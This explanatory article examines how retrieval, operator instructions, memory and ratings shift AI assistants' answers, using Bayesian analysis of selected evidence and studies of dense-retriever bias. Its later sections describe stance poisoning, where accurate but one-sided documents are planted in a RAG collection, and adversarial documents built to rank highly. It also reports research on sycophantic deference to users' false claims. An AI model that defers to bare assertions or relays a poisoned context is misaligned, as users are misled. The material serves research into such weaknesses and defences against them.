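# How Selected Sources and User Feedback Skew What AI Systems Believe

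## What an AI system is told, and what counts as its belief

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that generates text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing. The model has no independent view of the world. Its answer to a question depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on its context, which is the text available to it when it answers. People decide much of what goes into both. A developer picks the training text, a search company ranks some documents above others, a manufacturer publishes the studies that favour its product, and a user tells one side of a quarrel. When such choices favour one side, the model can reach a wrong conclusion even from material that contains no false statements.

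Some researchers plant one-sided documents in a collection and record how the model's answers change, others study models that agree too readily with their users, and others measure how a long conversation changes a model's stated opinions. They do not all mean the same thing by a model's "belief", or by an error in it.

### Seven channels into one answer

Suppose a shopper asks the assistant in a supermarket chain's app whether a certain sweetener is safe to eat every day. Seven kinds of material can shape the reply.

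| Channel | Who controls it | How far its effect reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer, who selects it, and indirectly everyone who wrote it | All users, for as long as the model stays in service |
| Operator's instructions | The company that runs the app | Every user of the app, until the company changes them |
| Retrieved documents | Their publishers, the keeper of the collection, and whoever sets the ranking | One answer, or the rest of the conversation if the text stays in the context; the same document can also come up for other users |
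| The user's message | The user | One answer, or the rest of the conversation |
| Earlier turns | The user and the model between them | The rest of the conversation |
| Stored memory | The user in part, and the software that selects what to keep | One user, across conversations, until someone deletes it |
| Ratings | The users who give them, and the developer who decides how to use them | All users of later models |

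*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly lists what goes into a context: instructions, external knowledge, tool definitions, memory, the state of the user or the world, and the request itself. It omits training text and ratings because they change the model's parameters before the conversation begins.

Training gives the model its starting point. If most of what people wrote about the sweetener repeats an early health scare, the model may lean that way before the shopper types anything, and she cannot inspect or edit that lean.

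In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, "operators" are the companies and individuals who build products on the model. They usually instruct it through a system prompt, which is text that precedes the conversation and that the user may not be able to see. Anthropic wants Claude to follow restrictive instructions if a legitimate business reason is plausible and the potential for harm is low, such as an airline's instruction not to discuss the weather. A supermarket could try to restrict answers to health questions about the products it stocks in a similar way. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover apps that other companies build on the same model.

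The assistant may then search for documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever scores the documents in a collection by how well they match the shopper's question. Software places the highest-scoring few in the context beside the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The keeper of the collection can update it without retraining the model, and a reader can trace the answer to its sources. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) warns that the more faithfully a model follows the retrieved material, the more likely its answer is to take on that material's stance. Anthropic classes search results and documents as "conversational inputs". It wants Claude to treat any instructions inside them as information rather than as commands, and to be more sceptical of a low-quality website than of a well-established programming tool.

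The shopper's wording also matters, since "is it safe?" and "it causes cancer, doesn't it?" give the model different input. Earlier turns matter too, including the model's own replies. If the assistant advised against artificial additives ten minutes ago, that advice is now part of its context, though it may have been shortened, because software can condense a long history to save space. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes the context of an agent, a system that works through several steps and uses tools, as text that the system repeatedly assembles, modifies and compresses.

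If the shopper had asked ChatGPT instead, stored memory could also have influenced the answer. *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Users can correct or delete what they find there, but deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it, and the list of sources under a reply may omit some of what shaped it. Memory can also change the wording of a web search. OpenAI's example is a dietary preference that refines a search for restaurants. Similarly, a remark the shopper made months ago about avoiding additives could affect which pages on the sweetener ChatGPT retrieves today.

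Ratings affect AI systems more slowly, because developers use people's preferences between answers to adjust later models, a step called preference training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' chats unless they opt out, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can make the whole conversation available for training even after they have opted out. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business customers, so a thumbs-down in the supermarket's app would normally not reach its training data. A thumbs-down in ChatGPT could, and it might then slightly affect what a later model tells other people.

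### Belief as a measurable quantity

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define belief by outputs alone. A *stated belief* is the model's response y to a question x. A *behaviour* is its choice of an action a from those available, which it makes through a tool call, the command by which a model operates other software. A *belief shift* is the change in either one after the model has accumulated some context c:

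p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c) and p(a | x, ∅) → p(a | x, c)

Here p is a probability, because a model samples its answers and may answer the same question differently each time. A single changed reply is therefore weak evidence of a shift. The symbol ∅ means no accumulated context. The training text and the wording of the question still affect the answer in that baseline.

Geng and colleagues measured stated beliefs with a choice between a supporting and an opposing statement, and with a rating from 0 to 100. They counted a change in rating as positive if it moved away from the model's original side. The two measures can give different results. A model that rates "this sweetener is safe" at 85 before some reading and at 60 afterwards has shifted by 25 points, but it would probably still choose "safe" over "unsafe". To measure behaviour, the researchers gave the model tasks in which each option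 implied a position, as picking a vegan restaurant implies something about veganism. For the sweetener, the task could be ordering soft drinks, with the assistant either including drinks containing it or leaving them out. In their tests, stated beliefs and behaviour often shifted together but by different amounts, so a study that measures only one of them gives an incomplete picture.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether it is useful to speak of a model's beliefs as well as its answers. The study used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models for 16 outputs on every case, three probability judgements and 13 decisions. From some of a model's outputs they inferred a single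 number between 0 and 1, its supposed degree of belief, and then tried to predict its other outputs from that number. The number would not help if the model's answers were unrelated to each other.

It helped a great deal with the most capable models. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for how often they put outcomes in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. In the best models, simply asking for a probability recovered more than 90% of this predictive performance. Weaker models did much worse on both measures, and some set a different threshold for the same decision when the prompt described it as a bet. Asking a leading model what it thinks is therefore a reasonable way to measure its belief, at least for one-off decisions about a yes-or-no unknown.

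Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times, and sampled several probability estimates after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning the model happened to produce. A belief about the sweetener therefore belongs to a model in a particular context, including the reasoning it has just produced, and two shoppers using the same model can encounter different beliefs.

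Philosophers ask for more than predictability. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions for something inside a model to count as a belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it at least plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but see a distinct possibility that the usual experiments fail to track them. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to speak loosely of beliefs in some of these systems. He traces the word to situations in which a person engages with the world, learns something and then acts differently, and he thinks less caution is needed as systems gain abilities such as retrieving web pages or running code. The behavioural definition does not depend on how these disputes are resolved.

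### What a changed answer can mean

A drawback of this definition is that it doesn't distinguish between different reasons for a changed answer. Suppose the assistant calls the sweetener safe, the shopper replies that it causes cancer, and the assistant then calls it risky. Geng and colleagues would count this as a shift in belief. The shopper's claim may have changed the model's estimate of the risk. But the model may instead be deferring to her, and would give someone else a different answer. Or it may be playing a part, perhaps because the supermarket's instructions told it to act as a natural-food enthusiast. Geng and colleagues concede in a footnote that outward answers need not match anything internal, and add that the same is true of people, who adjust their answers to look good.

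Some experiments distinguish deference to a user from a change in the model's own estimate. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took factual multiple-choice questions that four leading models answered correctly and added a user's endorsement of a wrong option. One version of the prompt said that the user would see the answer and might respond, while the other said that only an independent grader would see it. Both told the model that its score depended only on correctness. The user's mistaken belief shifted answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both versions, which counts against the idea that the models were trying to please whoever would see their answers. Preference training could still be responsible, since training on approval could instil a general habit of overrating users' claims that would operate even with no user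 present.

Some questions, such as who was in the wrong in a family argument, have no answer key to check a model's judgement against. For these cases, *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) presents the same situation twice, once from the user's perspective and once in a neutral third-person account. It counts any change in the model's judgement when the user's perspective is revealed as deference.

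Role-play is harder to exclude, because some experiments require it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) includes a set of instructions under which the model plays a person who has posted an opinion, is shown a challenger's reply, and must say whether the reply has changed "your view". A yes may show only the model's prediction of how such a person would react. Geng and colleagues avoided personas partly for this reason, but their debate task instructed each model to take a side, and part of the later answer may simply reflect that instruction.

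### False, selected and misread inputs

Imagine that ten sound studies of the sweetener exist. Eight find no harm, and two find harm at high doses. The assistant tells the shopper that the sweetener is dangerous.

Three different errors could lead the assistant to give the shopper the same sentence. Someone may have planted an invented study in the collection, making the input false. The search may have returned the two worrying studies and missed the other eight, so that every document was genuine but the selection was misleading. Or the assistant may have had all ten studies in its context and misread them, by ignoring the dose or by counting one press release and three news stories about it as four separate findings.

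Most defences target invented studies. Yang and colleagues use the term *stance poisoning* for deliberate selection, in which an attacker adds factually correct but one-sided documents to a collection. Fact-checking does not stop it, because each claim is correct. The usual quality scores for RAG systems do not stop it either, because they are higher when an answer agrees with its context, so an answer that restates a one-sided context can score well.

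Each fault needs a different test. A tester can find the eight missing studies by comparing the search results with all the studies that exist. To check whether the model misread the evidence, the tester has to supply all ten studies and see whether the answer is still wrong. Experiments that only give a model one-sided material and report that its answer changed cannot show whether it would have handled a fair set any better.

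### Shift and skew

An assistant is sometimes right to change its answer. If a regulator withdraws its approval of the sweetener and the assistant retrieves the notice, it should change its answer. Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct. Credible evidence is sometimes misleading, and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. The fault they identify is giving a user's bare assertion more weight than it deserves.

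Their results also show why never changing an answer is a poor goal for a model. Claude Opus 5 adopted the answer a user suggested in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98%, and the suggestion was right in half of these questions. A test that counted only concessions to users would have favored Opus 5 and missed its resistance to the more credible source.

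Skew is error or tilt that runs consistently in one direction, so it takes many answers to detect. Yang and colleagues score each answer +1 if it supports the proposition in question, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it is neutral, then average the scores over a set of controversial questions. An average well away from zero indicates that the system keeps presenting the same side. Zero is a sensible benchmark for their questions because they chose ones with real arguments on both sides and no accepted answer. It would be a bad benchmark for the sweetener because the evidence there is eight studies against two, and the two are confined to high doses. A reply that gave both sides equal weight would itself be skewed.

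A tester can measure shift by comparing the system's answer without context to its answer with the selected material. Measuring skew also requires some account of what a fair sample of the evidence would support, and on many disputed questions people do not agree on that either.

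## How selected evidence misleads a reasoner even when every item is true

The same five studies can justify near-certainty or no change in belief, depending on how they reached the reader. One can calculate the difference with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### One set of studies, several correct answers

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 on a claim mean that it is three times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 75%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, a paper on how buyers and sellers use information, writes the rule in this form:

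posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the reader sees an item of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that item if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. With several independent items, the reader multiplies the prior odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. Items are independent in this sense if, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, seeing one would not help predict the next.

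Suppose the shopper starts with even odds that the sweetener is safe. Each study supports that claim with probability 2/3 if the sweetener is safe and 1/3 if it isn't, so a supporting study doubles the odds and an opposing study halves them. The assistant finds five studies, four supporting and one opposing. If they are a fair sample, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½, or 8 to 1, and the probability that the sweetener is safe is 8/9, about 89%.

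Now suppose that a trade association supplied the five studies, and that it always supplies four favourable ones and one critical one to look balanced. It would have sent the same mixture whether or not the sweetener was safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The shopper's probability that the sweetener is safe stays at 50%, even though all five studies are genuine. Milgrom calls this kind of signal neutral because it leaves every prior belief unchanged.

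Usually she won't know which situation she is in. Suppose she gives even odds to a fair sample and to the trade association. A fair sample of five splits four to one in favour with probability 80/243 (33%) if the sweetener is safe and 10/243 (4%) if it isn't. The association's sample splits that way every time. The likelihood ratio for the whole set is then

(½ × 80/243 + ½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 10/243 + ½ × 1) ≈ 1.28

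which gives a probability of 56%. Averaging 89% and 50% would give about 69%, which is too high, because the split is also evidence about who chose the studies. The association always produces it and a fair sample seldom does, so the probability that the association chose them rises from 50% to 84%.

The 50% figure assumes that the association can always find four favourable studies. If only ten studies exist, the association will often fail to find four when the sweetener is unsafe, so finding four is some evidence that it is safe. The odds of safety are then about 2.2 to 1, or 69%. With thirty studies to choose from, the probability is again 50% to the nearest whole number.

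The selector's aim also matters. Suppose the shopper knows that ten studies exist and that the manufacturer picked the five most favourable. If one of those five is critical, the five left out must all be critical too, so the full record is four favourable studies and six critical ones. If a campaigner against the sweetener had instead picked the five least favourable, and only one was critical, the full record would be nine favourable studies and one critical one.

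| How the reader came to see four supporting studies and one opposing | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| A selector always shows four and one | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Either of the above, with even odds beforehand | 1.28 to 1 | 56% |
| A supporter of the claim picked the five most favourable of ten | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| An opponent of the claim picked the five least favourable of ten | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

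The reader can't tell from the five studies which row applies. To correct for selection, she needs some idea of what the selector had to choose from and how it chose, and she has to get that from outside the studies.

### Selection neglect

A reader who answers 89% in every row is treating selected evidence as if it were a fair sample. Economists call this selection neglect, and *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) defines it formally using an estimation task. A computer draws six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the participant estimates their average. She sees one number and guesses whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows her all the remaining numbers on the side she guessed, adding others if needed so that she sees at least three at this stage. She knows this procedure, so she can allow for the numbers she doesn't see. After a guess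 of "above", a hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, which is 70 on average.

If N is the number of visible values, the two benchmarks are

Bayesian belief: b_B = [sum of visible values + (6 − N) × expected hidden value] ÷ 6

full neglect: b_N = sum of visible values ÷ N

and Enke describes an actual belief as a mixture of the two:

b = (1 − χ) b_B + χ b_N + ε

The parameter χ measures the degree of neglect, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and ε is random error. In one round, the participant could see 130, 130, 150 and 70, while two 50s stayed hidden. The true average was 96.7. The Bayesian belief is 103.3, and the neglectful belief is 120, the average of the four visible numbers. Many participants in Enke's experiments averaged only the numbers they could see.

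Someone could also remember that two numbers are missing but assume they are typical, and fill in 100 for each. That gives 113.3, which removes less than half of the error. Telling a reader, or an AI model, that some evidence is missing may therefore not be enough, because the reader also has to know which way the missing evidence leans.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) uses the same idea to model a person whose AI adviser knows the answer and chooses what evidence to present. The person updates on each item without considering why the adviser chose it. Each item for a false answer multiplies the odds on that answer by about 2.7, so five items can overturn odds of 100 to 1 against it. The model assumes that the adviser can always find another item and that the person treats each one as independent. An adviser might seem to have endless evidence about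 a heavily researched substance, but would soon run out when discussing an obscure one.

A reader who follows Bayes' rule can still be misled if they don't account for how the evidence was selected. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had language models act as the court in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models read the evidence in three equal batches, with the items most favourable to the prosecution either first or last. After the first batch, GPT-5, instructed to update by Bayes' rule, convicted in 87% of cases when those items came first and 22% when they came last. For DeepSeek-V3.1 the rates were 56% and 12%. Bayes' rule prescribes large differences when a court treats its first batch as representative.

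On trials with roughly independent evidence, the larger models' stated probabilities of guilt correlated moderately with those given by Bayes' rule. But the order of the evidence affected verdicts even in models told to follow the rule. A correct calculation on the full evidence gives the same result in any order, because the order in which numbers are multiplied doesn't change their product. The models in the study, which also included Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer the most capable, so the size of these effects may have changed.

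### Correlation neglect

Applying Bayes' rule also gives the wrong answer if the assistant counts one piece of evidence several times. Suppose it finds three news articles that call the sweetener safe, all rewritten from one study. Treating them as independent gives odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, and a probability of 89%. The correct odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. Once the assistant has read one article, the other two each have a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would agree with it whether or not the sweetener is safe. The mistake gives one study as much weight as a fair sample of five studies in which four favor safety and one doesn't.

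When items of evidence depend on each other, the general rule is to weigh each one by its likelihood ratio given the items already seen. An article that repeats a study the reasoner has already seen but adds an independent test would then count only for the new test.

Counting repetitions as independent evidence is correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, define it with four computers that each produce an independent estimate of an unknown quantity, s₁ to s₄. The reader sees s₁ itself and three reports, each of which is the average of s₁ and one of the other estimates. She knows this, so she can work backwards to the original four and average them. If she neglects the overlap to a degree χ, her belief is

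b = s̄ + (3/8) χ (s₁ − s̄₋₁)

where s̄ is the average of all four estimates and s̄₋₁ is the average of the three other than s₁. At full neglect (χ = 1), the shared source s₁ gets five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

In one task the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the reader saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The rational belief was 7.75 and the neglectful one 9.88. The true value was 10, so the faulty method happened to come closer. This can easily happen with four noisy estimates, which is a reason not to judge a method by one answer.

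Enke and Zimmermann point out that, over many tasks, double-counting makes beliefs swing too far but leaves them correct on average, because the shared source is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Repetition alone therefore produces overconfidence, and a consistent bias appears when someone chooses what to repeat. If the manufacturer issues press releases only for favourable studies, the rewrites all exaggerate the evidence in the same direction, and a reader who overlooks both the selection and the shared source makes two errors that reinforce each other. Experiments are needed to show whether language models double-count in this way.

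### What a sceptical reader can infer from silence

A reader who understands the selector can sometimes infer what it omitted. In Milgrom's model, a salesman whose commission rises with sales holds several pieces of data about a product of unknown quality. He can reveal or conceal each piece but cannot misstate any, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows all this and treats anything the salesman withholds as bad news. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour and the buyer's conclusions fit what the salesman does, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase.

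Suppose every sweetener has a certified safety grade from 1 to 5, with all grades equally common, and manufacturers can publish the grade or keep quiet. If they all kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 3, so manufacturers with a 4 or a 5 would publish. Buyers would then assume that an unpublished grade was between 1 and 3, with an average of 2, so manufacturers with a 3 would publish too, and after them those with a 2. Only manufacturers with a 1 would still keep quiet, and buyers would know that an unpublished grade was a 1.

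Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always show all the data if the buyer would otherwise underrate the product, so the buyer never underrates it. Since the buyer's estimates are right on average, he can't overrate any product either, and he must rate each one at what the full data would support.

This result depends on several conditions, and selected evidence can mislead again when they fail. One condition is that buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding a grade. Suppose that half of all sweeteners have never been graded, and that buyers cannot tell an untested product from one with a hidden grade. The untested products are average, at 3, so silence is no longer a clear sign of a bad grade. In equilibrium, manufacturers with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, and buyers estimate that products without a disclosed grade average about 2.6. They overrate the products with a hidden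 1 or 2 and underrate the untested ones, even though they reason correctly and nobody has lied to them.

Disclosure must also be free, because if publishing a result is expensive, silence may mean only that the result was not worth the cost. Adding sources does not necessarily solve this problem. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each source may reveal less because others are revealing more, and an additional source can leave the reader worse off.

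The result also changes when the buyer can take in only some of the data. Milgrom finds an equilibrium for this case in which the salesman always presents the most favourable items. The buyer protects himself by assuming that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. The 20% in the table comes from the same reasoning. This inference works only if the buyer knows how many items the salesman had and what the salesman wanted. A buyer who neglects selection does not make the inference, so the salesman loses nothing by hiding bad results.

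An AI assistant that reads search results often lacks this knowledge. It may receive five documents and no list of the others the search could have returned. A study may be missing because a manufacturer withheld it, because it used different words from the shopper's question, or because nobody carried it out, so assuming the worst about every gap would also lead to errors. The assistant could draw firmer conclusions if it also had a public register of studies, because it could then identify registered studies with no published results.

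### Why checking each fact does not detect the skew

Fact-checking each study cannot reveal how the studies were selected. In the opening example, the fair sample and the trade association's sample could contain the same five studies. Any test that examines the studies one at a time, however good, must give the same result for both samples, even though one sample justifies a probability of 89% and the other 50%. The skew comes from how the five studies were selected from all those the reader might have seen.

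Milgrom's salesman would pass every such check, since in the model he can be vague but cannot make a false report. He can truthfully say that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard when it barely meets it. A careful buyer may infer from this wording that the product does not exceed the standard by much. The buyer again gets there by considering why the salesman chose those words, not just whether they are accurate.

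A source that selects its evidence is easier to detect over many claims than over one. A fair sample of five documents would split four to one in favour of a claim about a third of the time if the claim is true, and much less often if it is false. A source that supplied exactly that split on twenty claims would almost certainly be choosing its material, even if every document was accurate. A source that varied the split between claims would be harder to catch.

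## What document search puts in front of the model

The trade association chose its five studies on purpose. In a RAG system, software usually selects text only for how well it matches the question, but the selection can still be one-sided. A typical system turns the user's message into one or more search queries, compares them with a stored collection of passages, rescores the best matches with a slower model, and copies the top few into the context, discarding some information at each step.

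### From a question to a similarity score

The assistant often searches for something other than the shopper's exact words. A language model may rewrite "is it OK to have this every day?" as "sweetener daily intake safety", because her message doesn't name the sweetener. It may also split a broad question into narrower ones, such as cancer risk, effects on weight and effects on children. Rewriting can drop part of what she meant, and splitting limits which aspects of the subject the search covers. Those three queries would return little about how the sweetener compares with sugar, which may matter most to someone with diabetes. The queries can also reflect her own slant.

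Software reduces the documents in a similar way before she asks anything, first by cutting them into passages. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, used passages of 512 words, each overlapping the next by half. A study's main finding may be in one passage and the dose at which it applies in another, so the search can return the finding without the dose.

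An encoder, which is a language model trained for this purpose, then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The encoder in the stance-poisoning experiment of Yang and colleagues produces 1,024 numbers per passage. The system encodes the query too, and calculates

score(q, d) = h(q) · h(d)

where h(q) and h(d) are the vectors of the query and the document. The dot means that the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Researchers call retrievers that work this way dense retrievers, to distinguish them from older ones that match words.

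A high similarity score means that a passage resembles the query. If the query is about a sweetener's safety, passages titled "Why this sweetener is safe" and "Why this sweetener is not safe" can both score well, and so can a false passage. A study of enzyme activity in rats may score badly even if it is the best evidence on safety. The score doesn't check whether a document supports a given statement. The benchmark *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) uses a language model for that check and warns it against mistaking "superficial textual overlap" for support.

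### What else raises a score

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured which features of a document affect the score a retriever gives it. They took encyclopedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, wrote a simple question about each fact, and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect, using 250 questions for each comparison. The retrievers scored a single sentence containing the answer higher than the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. Scores also rose when the answer came at the start, when the document spelled a name exactly as the question did, and when it repeated that name. These features often affected the score more clearly than whether the document contained the answer.

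Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the advantage of short texts to representing each passage as a single vector. Many retrievers average over all the words in a passage, so sentences on other topics dilute the relevant one. A press release that opens with the sweetener's name and keeps repeating it therefore has an advantage over a long review of twelve sweeteners.

The researchers also combined these features. One document named the subject twice and added a sentence about it, but left out the answer. The other contained the answer, with four sentences from an unrelated article on either side. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8% of pairs. Few real pages make a fact this hard to find, so an ordinary search should fail much less often. When the researchers added a wrong answer to the repetitive document, that document still outscored the correct one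 every time, and two GPT-4o models answered less accurately with it than with no document.

Much of this comes from training. Most dense retrievers learn from queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant. Training moves each query's vector towards that of its relevant passage and away from others, so anything that sets the marked passages apart can raise a score, even if it has nothing to do with relevance. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) trained eight language models as retrievers on data in which the relevant text came at the beginning, middle, or end, or was spread evenly across all positions. On one benchmark, a model trained on early evidence scored 0.778 when the evidence came early and 0.447 when it came late. The same model trained on late evidence scored 0.475 and 0.743, respectively. Evenly spread training data made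 scores more even across positions, so developers can reduce this bias without redesigning the retriever.

A retriever can also favour answers it already associates with a question. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared passages that differed only in the answer they named. Across eight retrievers, passages scored higher when the retriever's own language model assigned their answer a higher probability, even if the passage stated the wrong relation between the answer and the subject. The tests used simple facts, but if disputed questions work the same way, a retriever whose training text often linked the sweetener with cancer would rank passages about cancer above those about other effects before the assistant's model reads any of them.

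### Machine-written text

In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that dense retrievers ranked text written by language models above human text with the same meaning, and called this source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) linked the effect to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and according to the paper, retrievers score such text as more relevant than it is.

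Later tests confirmed the effect in many retrievers but changed the explanation. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced it in four retrievers and found that all four had been trained on MS MARCO, a large public set of queries with relevance labels. They then tested retrievers before and after that training on collections of human passages and machine rewrites of them. They scored how well each retriever ranked the relevant passages of each kind, and expressed the gap as a percentage of the average of the two scores. Before the training, the retriever Contriever favoured human text by 19.9% on scientific claims and 17.7% on general questions. Afterwards it favoured machine text by 25.5% and 22.6%. They also measured perplexity inside the retrievers and found that it matched relevance little better than chance.

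Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, although a few of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight, including general-purpose models, gave mixed results. Length did not explain the bias, which remained after the researchers lengthened the machine-written passages.

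Huang and colleagues traced the bias to the labels. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable and use slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest, and machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. Predictability alone correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores, with an absolute value between 0.02 and 0.03, so the retrievers must also be using features that the researchers did not isolate. Choosing training examples so that the irrelevant passages were as polished as the relevant ones reduced the bias, as did removing the corresponding component from the vectors.

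The rewrites in these experiments kept the meaning of the originals, so the bias favours a style of writing regardless of the opinion expressed. It would skew an answer toward one side only if that side published more machine-written text. For example, a manufacturer that ran its press releases through a language model might gain a few places in the search rankings over a patients' group that wrote its own.

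### Reranking and the final cut

A reranker processes the query and a passage together, so it can detect, for example, that a passage about daily intake concerns a different sweetener than the query does. Because running it on a whole collection would take too long, it scores only the retriever's shortlist and cannot recover a study that the retriever missed.

Rerankers also score relevance and can favour misleading text. Amirshahi and colleagues gave one a pool of documents on health questions with known answers. About 78% of the documents were adversarial (written or altered to mislead), and about 13% were correct and helpful. In the reranker's top ten passages, the adversarial share was 92% for questions about COVID-19 and 94% for general health questions, while the helpful share fell to 5%. GPT-4.1 answered 13% of neutrally worded general health questions correctly with those passages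 and 89% without any documents. The adversarial documents came from methods designed to produce high rankings, so ordinary misleading pages may not rank as high.

The system then keeps a fixed number of passages, often five or ten. If it keeps five, the sixth has no effect on the answer, however narrowly it missed. Three of the five may be rewrites of the same press release, because similar texts tend to match the query about equally well.

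### Adding accurate documents on one side

Yang and colleagues measured how much one-sided documents can change a complete system's answers. They wrote 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. The starting collection held about 35 documents for and against per topic, among many thousands of unrelated ones. They then added two, four, five or seven documents per topic, with supporting and opposing documents in separate versions of the collection. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and found every verifiable claim supported by its sources.

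The retriever passed its top five passages to Claude Opus 4.8, and another model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. On the stance scale from −1 to +1, a score of +0.373 means supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 percentage points. With no added documents, the score was +0.043.

| Documents added per topic | Average share of the topic's documents | Score after adding supporting documents | Score after adding opposing documents |
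|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The shift grew with every increase in the share. Yang and colleagues repeated the test at an 18.9% share with four other models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-31B, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. All four moved in the direction of the added documents, though Gemma barely moved when the documents were opposing. Scores ranged from +0.318 to +0.495 with supporting documents and from −0.095 to −0.424 with opposing ones.

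Retrieval amplified the imbalance. The added texts made up 18.9% of the topic's documents but filled an average of 1.7 of the five places in the context (35%) when supporting and 1.4 (28%) when opposing. They were all between 45 and 82 words long, while the existing documents ran to as many as 361. A language model wrote the added texts, but retrievers of the family used here showed no consistent preference for machine-written text in tests by Huang and colleagues.

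The instructions probably made the shift larger. They required the model to answer only from the documents, in three to five sentences, without saying that the documents were insufficient. An assistant that could draw on its training, or point out that its sources all took one side, might shift less.

### Varied wording and varied stance

Search engineers already have a standard way to stop near-identical results from filling the top places. Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, selects passages one at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling those already selected:

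d* = argmax over d in R∖S of [ λ Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) max over dⱼ in S of Sim(d, dⱼ) ]

Here R is the set of candidates, S is the set already selected, and Sim is the similarity between two vectors. The weight λ sets the balance between relevance and novelty, and argmax means the system selects the candidate with the highest value.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the system has already selected a passage arguing that animal trials show the sweetener to be safe. One remaining candidate argues that decades of human use also show it to be safe. Its similarity is 0.80 to the query and 0.55 to the selected passage, so its value is 0.40 − 0.275 = 0.125. Another candidate argues that the animal trials were badly designed. A rebuttal often shares more words with the argument it disputes than a supporting argument based on different evidence does, and this one discusses the same trials in the same vocabulary.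 Its similarity is 0.78 to the query and 0.75 to the selected passage, so its value is only 0.39 − 0.375 = 0.015. The formula therefore picks the second argument for safety over the rebuttal.

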